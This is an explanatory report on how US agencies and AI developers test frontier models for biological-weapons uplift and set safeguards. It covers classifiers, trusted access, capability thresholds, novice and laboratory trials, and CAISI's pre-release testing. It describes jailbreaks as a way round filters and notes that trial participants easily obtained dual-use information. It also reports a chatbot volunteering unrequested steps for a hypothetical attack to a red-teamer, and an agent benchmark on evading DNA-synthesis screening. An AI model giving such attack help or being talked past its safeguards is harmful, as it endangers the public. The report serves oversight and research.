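# How the US Government and AI Developers Set Biosecurity Safeguards for AI Models

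## The risk, the vocabulary and the agencies involved

Biosecurity is the work of preventing the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It now includes work on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because knowledge that helps a researcher find a treatment can also help someone build a weapon. In the United States, the companies that develop these models make most of the decisions about them. They test for dangerous abilities, set restrictions and decide which customers get fewer restrictions. Federal agencies also test models, mostly under voluntary agreements, and the Biden and Trump administrations have differed over the purpose of that testing.

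Experts have not agreed on how large the risk is. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5, one of its Claude models, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help. Anthropic was judging its own product, and companies have reasons both to play down such findings and to advertise them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measured opinion, and the respondents probably had little experience of growing viruses. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk, but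 he called the scientific community and policymakers "unprepared". The Irish Times carried the article as *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*.

### Why biology is hard to police

A live vaccine contains a living form of the germ it protects against, so its makers have to grow that germ. Anthropic gives this as the most obvious case of the problem and adds captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop captopril, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. They wanted the same property that made the venom dangerous, so they could not have developed the drug without the dangerous step.

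Researchers call such work *dual-use* because it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A ban on dangerous topics would stop vaccine makers as well as attackers. An AI model can't easily tell the two apart because it has only text to go on, with no view of the laboratory, the freezer or the biosafety officer. A question about growing a virus reads much the same whether it comes from a vaccine team or from someone imitating one.

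In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat assessment reporting that between December and August it had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens reported that in two of the five, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses, which enhances a pathogen to understand it and its potential to start a pandemic. This work has a scientific purpose, so the requests alone don't establish an intent to build weapons. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are doing dual-use research and "routinely evade our access controls", not as a sign of imminent attack. It concluded that a developer needs to know something about the account and institution behind a request as well as the words in it.

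Groups without state backing raise a different worry. Several people who work on biological risk brought up Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, in interviews for an article that appeared in The Irish Times. The case is good evidence that a group intending to carry out such an attack can exist, but it is weak evidence about how hard a biological weapon is to make, because sarin is a chemical. The fear is that AI lowers the skill such a group needs.

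### The vocabulary, by way of one question

Suppose a virologist at a small company asks Fable 5 a technical question about a virus. A *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects requests or answers in a restricted area, checks the question first. A classifier can produce a false positive, which blocks something harmless, or a false negative, which lets something harmful through. Here it flags the question because Anthropic counts virology as dual-use, along with toxicology and molecular design. The system then sends the question to a less capable model, Opus 5, which is called a *fallback*. The virologist gets a weaker answer than Fable 5 would have given, and an attacker asking the same question would too.

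She might reword the question until the classifier lets it pass. That would be a *jailbreak*, a method of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. The legitimate alternative is a *trusted access programme*, in which the developer vets users and gives those who pass a model with fewer restrictions. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life science professionals versions of the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

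If a government tester asks the public version of a model for help with something dangerous and gets a refusal, the tester learns that the refusal works on that question, but not what the model could have answered. A developer may therefore supply a *reduced-safeguard model*, a version with weaker refusals and filters or none at all. It gives the tester roughly what an attacker would have after a perfect jailbreak.

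With such a model, the tester can start to estimate *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over what they could do with other available resources. Anthropic defines it more strictly, as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". Under either definition, uplift depends on what the person could do without the AI. For example, a model that only recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who can get the textbook. Uplift also varies with expertise, so a model that would help a novice a great deal might offer a virologist almost nothing.

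### Three decisions, and who makes them

How dangerous a model is, what it refuses by default, and who is exempt from those refusals are separate questions, though arguments about AI and biology often confuse them. The answer to one does not determine the others. Anthropic judged Fable 5 dangerous enough in biology to block almost all biology queries at launch, but still released it to the public because the block let people in other fields start using it. The company estimated that a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

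The developer formally decides how dangerous its model is. It defines a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, and judges whether the model has reached it. Outside testers, including federal ones, supply evidence for that judgement. The federal government has come closest to making the judgement itself in cybersecurity. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump asked the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as "covered" based on their cyber capability. The order's framework is voluntary, and there is no equivalent order for biology.

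The developer also decides what the model refuses. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote the rules that the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on changes, made the final decisions itself, and retrained the classifier on the result. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has no say in those decisions. Its parent agency, NIST, lists evaluations, guidelines and help with voluntary standards among the centre's functions on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, but no power to approve or veto a company's safeguards.

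Developers also choose who gets the exemptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run a trusted access programme and do the vetting themselves. They may come to rely on other organisations' controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that pharmaceutical companies routinely handle dangerous biological material under their own protocols, and that AI companies can "piggyback" on them. That would work well for a large drug company, but it is less clear how it would help a university group or start-up without such protocols.

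The federal government can influence a company's safeguards by means other than formal authority, and it sometimes pushes for looser ones. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". The dispute was not about biology, but any developer negotiating with the government over safeguards will have noticed it.

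### The agencies and the developers

CAISI has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) reports that the Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023. The president had signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI two days earlier. The Commerce Department reported that by the order's first anniversary, the institute had staff and testing agreements with leading companies, and had tested one model before its release.

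President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month he also signed a new order to reverse what the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) called "harmful Biden Administration AI policies". The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

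The centre got its third name after an order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By 12 October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order does not change historical documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so both names remain in use. NIST's CAISSI page, for example, still refers to a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish in statute a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which shares the initials CAISI but has "Security" in place of "Standards".

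Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core function, evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, stayed largely the same through the first renaming. That seems right for biosecurity, which NIST still lists among the "demonstrable risks" the centre should focus on. Its other duties have changed considerably. In 2023 Akin Gump listed algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content among the institute's tasks. NIST's current list omits these and includes assessing adversaries' systems and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The centre is small for this range of work, with $10 million a year and, as of November 2026, no permanent director.

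The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, also controls exports of sensitive American technology, deciding what may go abroad and to whom. It used that power to authorise sales of advanced AI chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 also involved this power.

The White House sets the policy that the agencies carry out, largely through executive orders. In October 2026 it created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the agencies. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

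The national laboratories are the Energy Department's research centres. According to the government's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site, they take part in the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science. They are connected to model testing through the department, which is one of the bodies CAISI works with to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so classified work on weapons would presumably fall to institutions like these laboratories.

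The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. It has been a partner of the American centre from the start, when UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute.

This report refers repeatedly to five AI developers: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Microsoft, and xAI (Grok). As of May 2026, all five had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI. Tom's Hardware described them as every major US frontier laboratory, though the group does not include Meta.

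Developers also bring in outside evaluators. Companies hire or consult the specialists SecureBio and Red Queen Bio on biological risk, and the Center for AI Safety builds benchmarks, including one for virology. RAND, a US think tank, has a group working on AI and biology. According to The Irish Times, the group's head, Steph Guerra, said that no one can test biology "end to end", since that would mean testing someone actually building a bioweapon.

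### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The 2024 dates below come from EA Crux Project, an unofficial online reference.

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, a date preserved in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.
- 1 November 2023: The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign agreements giving the institute access to their models.
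- November 2024: The US and UK institutes publish their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Order 14110.
- 3 June 2025: The institute becomes CAISI.
- July 2025: The administration issues its AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to lead national security assessments of models.
- 5 May 2026: Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach.
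- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity.
- 7 August 2026: Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic discloses the five disrupted cases.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence".
- 4 October 2026: President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, among its leaders.
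- 12 October 2026: A Reuters report, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relays news of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials.
- 8 November 2026: Two former officials say that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

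## How biological uplift is measured

Measuring uplift requires comparing how well people do with an AI model to how well similar people do without one. Many biology tests measure only one of the two. Some test the model without a user, and someone then has to judge how much its answers would help an attacker.

The tests also vary in how closely they resemble laboratory work. A developer can quickly run a quiz on each new model. A trial in which beginners grow cells and assemble DNA takes months, and developers have usually released newer models by the time researchers publish the results. Developers therefore tend to base release decisions on the quicker, less realistic tests.

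### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Software grades the model's answers, and the tester compares its score with those of human experts or earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the model cards that developers publish with their models and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The group argues that benchmarks make numerical comparison between companies and over time easier than any other type of evaluation does.

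The best-known test in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model scored 43.8% when SecureBio published the test. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

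The test's format partly explains why experts averaged only 22% on questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that test-takers had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague or run the experiment again. The models' higher scores are impressive, but the exam leaves out much of how virologists solve problems.

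Low scores on such a test are more informative than high ones. If a model can't answer questions about failed experiments, it probably can't help a beginner fix one. If it can answer them, the beginner still has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Experts also write benchmark questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't know to use. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio leaders Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

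### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. In biology, a specialist may spend hours asking a model what an attacker might ask, judging whether the answers are accurate and whether they go beyond what is easy to find. The specialist's own knowledge is the baseline, and there is usually no control group.

Chatbots' answers have alarmed some red-teamers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays New York Times interviews, reports that a chatbot offered David Relman of Stanford unrequested steps for a hypothetical attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The chatbot's developer added safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported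 answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm.

The two sides disagree mostly about the baseline. If the information was already public, the companies can say that the model added nothing. But a person without training may not be able to find scattered public facts or put them in order, and a model that suggests the next step unprompted makes it less necessary to know what to ask. An expert's transcript can't show how much the model would help such a person, because the expert already has the knowledge. Relman could tell at once that an answer was good, but a beginner might have ignored it or trusted a wrong one just as much.

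A control group helps measure uplift. In a RAND red-team exercise, some teams planned attacks with a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, and others planned without one. Chan and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. However, the exercise used much older models and compared only written plans.

### Novices at a computer

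A trial with novices measures uplift more directly, because researchers give some people an AI model, withhold it from others and compare the results. In an early trial with 100 participants, OpenAI found that GPT-4 improved the accuracy of answers about creating biological threats at most slightly compared with internet access alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, got a very different result with mid-2025 models. They recruited two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between having LLMs and having only the internet. Another 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They typically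 did one long coding or design task each, with or without LLMs. The study had eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those with LLMs could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had taken four of the eight benchmarks, and the novices with LLMs outscored them on three of those four. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

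This is strong evidence that mid-2025 models helped beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. But a ratio can make the help sound larger than it was, because it omits the actual scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored 28%, so they beat the experts but still got most questions wrong. The trial was also small, participants knew which condition they were in, and some had previously worked on testing language models or writing prompts. In one of the long tasks, the researchers gave the novices the key published paper. They think this probably reduced the measured benefit, since an LLM could have helped the novices find it.

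The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices seem to have overruled good answers, asked poor questions or given up too early. Training might close that gap, in which case the trial understates what a more practised user could get from the models. Another way to close it is to let the model do most of the work by itself.

### Agent tasks

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task in many steps and use tools, for example to run code or search a database. Agent tests compare the finished work with an expert's or with a known correct result. They are closer to real use than a quiz is because an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

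SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA suppliers' screening, and programming laboratory robots. Chan and colleagues report that all the agents did better than the median expert. In three laboratory validation experiments, a robot followed scripts written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

The comparison with experts somewhat favored the agents. *ABC-Bench* consists largely of tasks that an agent can do by writing code, and its experts were biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience. For some tasks, they would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. *ABC-Bench* lists this as a limitation and recommends letting people use their usual tools. An agent's advantage over biologists at scripting therefore shows less than "better than an expert" suggests.

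In March 2026, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tried a case study instead. One of them, Kamile Lukosiute, had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. Using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, she set out to repeat a published experiment in which other researchers had retrained Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, on viral data that its developers had left out for safety. She succeeded in one weekend, for about the price of a games console, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

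The newsletter took this as confirmation that coding agents are a major biosecurity risk, but a study of one person is too little evidence for that conclusion. The study also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody tried the same task without the agent. The participant was an AI engineer who already had much of the skill needed to retrain a model, and she was following a published example. The retrained model in that example had only modest ability at the task its makers tested, and both efforts produced only software. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a lack of biological training would by itself keep someone from altering such a model. In a broader test, *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents rebuilt some functions of biological AI tools but failed to reproduce the intended behaviour of a more complex one.

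### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in which participants had to keep cells alive, which none of the tests above requires. Most of the team work at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to LLMs and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

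The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to do the work, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off so that refusals by the classifiers could not explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

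The trial's preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that the models don't help. Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning that the LLM group succeeded about four-fifths as often. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the LLM group had finished, their rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio would have risen to about 1.2. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

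So few people finished because they had to complete a series of tasks, and the chances of success at each one multiply. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three only about 6% of the time. The researchers had expected far more successes, planning the trial around rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Given the actual rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

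The researchers also used a statistical model to combine results from all five tasks, including two simpler measuring exercises. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) They put the probability of any improvement at about 85%, but the interval also includes no effect and a lower success rate. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. Its upper limit may be the most useful result, because it suggests that LLMs are unlikely to multiply the average success rate by much more than 2.5 for these models and users.

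The LLM group had a clearer advantage in partial progress, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such a head start into a finished product, but reaching a late step sooner would not help an attacker who always gets stuck there.

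The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to buy materials or equip a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so even those who completed all three had not shown that they could run a project from start to finish. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, both of which an attacker could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

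### Why the models did not help more

A common explanation is *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by doing and watching rather than reading. Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and it is easier to learn how healthy cells look from a video than from a paragraph. People who used the LLMs more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs became less confident that the models were useful, while those without became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them.

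But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the LLMs also frequently gave incorrect advice, including on which DNA fragments to use and how to join them. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, is a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models.

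This makes the trial's result seem more likely to become outdated as chatbots improve. A more accurate chatbot could help beginners who failed because the chatbot sent them to the wrong materials, without their having to learn anything new, but it would do little for those who failed because they lacked manual skill. It is impossible to tell from the transcripts how many failures had each cause. Beginners who get the right advice may still ruin the experiment, and only another laboratory trial with current models would establish how often.

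*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, goes further. It argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the participants without LLMs learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because of the tacit knowledge involved. But over 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

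The estimates of 4.16 from the computer trial and 1.4 from the laboratory trial are hard to compare because the trials had different participants, tasks and definitions of success. The models came from the same generation, and most of the uplift may well disappear in laboratory work, but the gap could also reflect those differences between the trials. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately and reporting results by the user's level of expertise.

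### From test results to thresholds

Each developer weighs the results of several kinds of test together to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and none has a formula for doing so. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, for example, covers trials in which participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and several sets of questions.

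Whether a company adds safeguards can depend on whether it has to prove a danger or rule one out. The bar for action is much lower when it has to rule the danger out. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 without having shown that it gave dangerous uplift. Anthropic explained that model performance on its evaluations had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic technical backgrounds. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI and Google also increased their precautions that year on similar grounds. Opus 4 was later among the models tested in the laboratory trial, which could neither confirm nor dismiss the concern.

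Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to the unofficial notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, and treats the later Mythos 5.1 as having the same ability. The company relies on classifiers, access controls and other safeguards to reduce the risk, and called the remaining risk from Mythos Preview "very low but not negligible".

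CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which would be harder to make and could be harder to defend against. The worry is that a model could help a well-resourced team that lacks the rare specialists such a project would need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, the company changed the test from whether a model could "significantly help" such a team to whether it could "functionally substitute" for the missing expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model that saved a team of experts half their time would help them significantly, but it wouldn't replace them. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but it also lets a more capable model stay below the threshold.

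The novice trials provide almost no evidence about CB-2, because experts start from a different baseline and need different help. Mueller and Donoughe describe uplift to top experts as the hardest kind to measure. There are few such people to recruit, and a realistic test would come close to designing a weapon. A small percentage gain for an expert could also matter more than a large one for a beginner. Developers therefore rely heavily on expert judgement for CB-2, the threshold with the worst potential consequences.

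OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is its High level. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied the level as a precaution in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. A higher level, Critical, includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, so it is roughly comparable to CB-2.

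Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. Its 2025 biology threshold put more emphasis on harm, covering models that could significantly help an actor with few resources cause mass casualties. The company also sets an alert point below the threshold so that it can respond before a model reaches the threshold. All three developers are concerned with unskilled or poorly resourced attackers, but they describe the attacker, the amount of help and the resulting harm differently. If one company's model has reached its threshold and another's hasn't, that is therefore weak evidence about which model is more dangerous.

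### Checking a developer's judgement

Most outsiders have to rely on what the developer publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under it, a company would disclose what it tested, how it ran the test and how the results informed its decision. A reader could then spot an unfair expert baseline, for example. The standard wouldn't help with results that a company withholds because they are hazardous.

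A reviewer with confidential access can examine some of the withheld material. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered known and novel weapons in separate sections, and Andrew Liu of SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological material. SecureBio described this as the first external review of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. A reviewer can check whether the withheld results match the public summary, whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The reviewer can't establish that the tests measure real-world danger, and normally sees only what the company chooses to share.

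A parallel review shows that an invited reviewer with this access can publicly disagree with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received non-public material from Anthropic and examined the same report's section on the risks of AI automating research and development, not biological weapons. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

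SecureBio's position was more complicated, because it helped build some of the tests behind Anthropic's judgements. The unofficial reference page *SecureBio* lists the organisation's virology test and tasks on evading DNA screening among the evaluations it co-developed for use on Mythos Preview. Mueller and Donoughe also report that SecureBio licenses evaluations to several frontier developers and has a biology research contract with CAISI, which runs its own tests of models before release. This work gives SecureBio rare expertise, but it also means that a developer looking for an independent view may be turning to one of its own suppliers. Few organisations without such ties have the knowledge to provide that view.

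These reviews also happen only when the developer invites them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic did not request an outside audit for its August 2026 report, which contains the new wording for CB-2.

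## How government testers examine models before release

Government testers see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, much as SecureBio and METR saw Anthropic's confidential material by invitation. CAISI has standing agreements with five developers, so it can settle the basic terms with them before a new model is ready.

The most complete public record of such a test is for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the US and UK institutes examined together before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. The model is long out of date, but its test included most of the steps that CAISI describes today, and accounts of later tests cover the rest.

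### The agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could probably have stopped sharing its models without breaking the law, although it would have broken a public promise.

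NIST (2026) described more of the terms in slides it presented in March. CAISI shares its results with the developer confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer waives its terms of service so that testers can attempt jailbreaks. Without the waiver, the company might mistake a tester for a customer breaking its rules and suspend the account.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which Tom's Hardware identified as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not list the clauses that changed, but its stated emphasis moved from safety research and work with the UK in 2024 to national security,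 voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of international competition in AI in 2026. The announcement left out the UK, although CAISI and UK AISI still work together. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which examined a Chinese model but did not cover biology.

The Action Plan of July 2025 is the closest thing CAISI has to a mandate for biological testing. As quoted in NIST's slides, the plan calls for the government to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations". That phrase doesn't mention biology, but CAISI applies it there. The slides describe its national security work as coordinating other agencies and assessing models for dual-use abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology. CAISI therefore has to keep its biological tests current as models improve, but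 the quoted instruction doesn't specify which tests to use or what result should cause concern, and it doesn't require CAISI to publish the results. The plan does call for NIST to publish evaluations "as appropriate" in one area, which is whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship.

### What the company hands over

NIST reported in May 2026 that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, which leaves room for exceptions. It also matters which safeguards the developer removes. Commercial models are usually trained to refuse certain requests (a model-level safeguard), and separate classifiers usually check requests and answers (a system-level safeguard). A developer can switch off the classifiers without changing the model, but a model without trained refusals is a different version.

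CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese model's capabilities with those of American models. CAISI tested the American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards off. Their trained refusals stayed on, so a score could still understate a model's abilities. The tests covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. The error could be larger in a test of dangerous biology, where models are more likely to refuse.

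For some tests, developers have removed both kinds of protection. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave the two institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents about how the safeguards worked.

Testers sometimes examine a model without receiving a copy of it. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI sent questions to the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and got answers back. Because anyone can download the Chinese models, CAISI ran those on its own cloud-based servers. Remote access lowers the risk that someone steals the model from the government. But whoever hosts the model may be able to read the questions, which would be unacceptable if a question drew on secret knowledge of a weapon.

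### Testing what the model knows about biology

The testers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet first ran early versions of their tests on a set of development tasks and read the results by hand, looking for problems that made the model seem less capable than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and software before running the full tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that this process makes the results more realistic, because real users also have time to learn how to get the best from a model.

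The practice round can make a large difference. When the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 later that year, the version they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how they changed the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Without these changes, they would partly have measured bugs that OpenAI could quickly fix.

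For biology, the US institute used part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark whose public version had 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. The questions cover practical research tasks, such as interpreting a DNA sequence or reading a table in a paper. The institute preferred it to tests of textbook knowledge because models already matched experts on many of those, so a slightly higher score would have revealed little. LAB-Bench also included PhD-level experts' scores for comparison.

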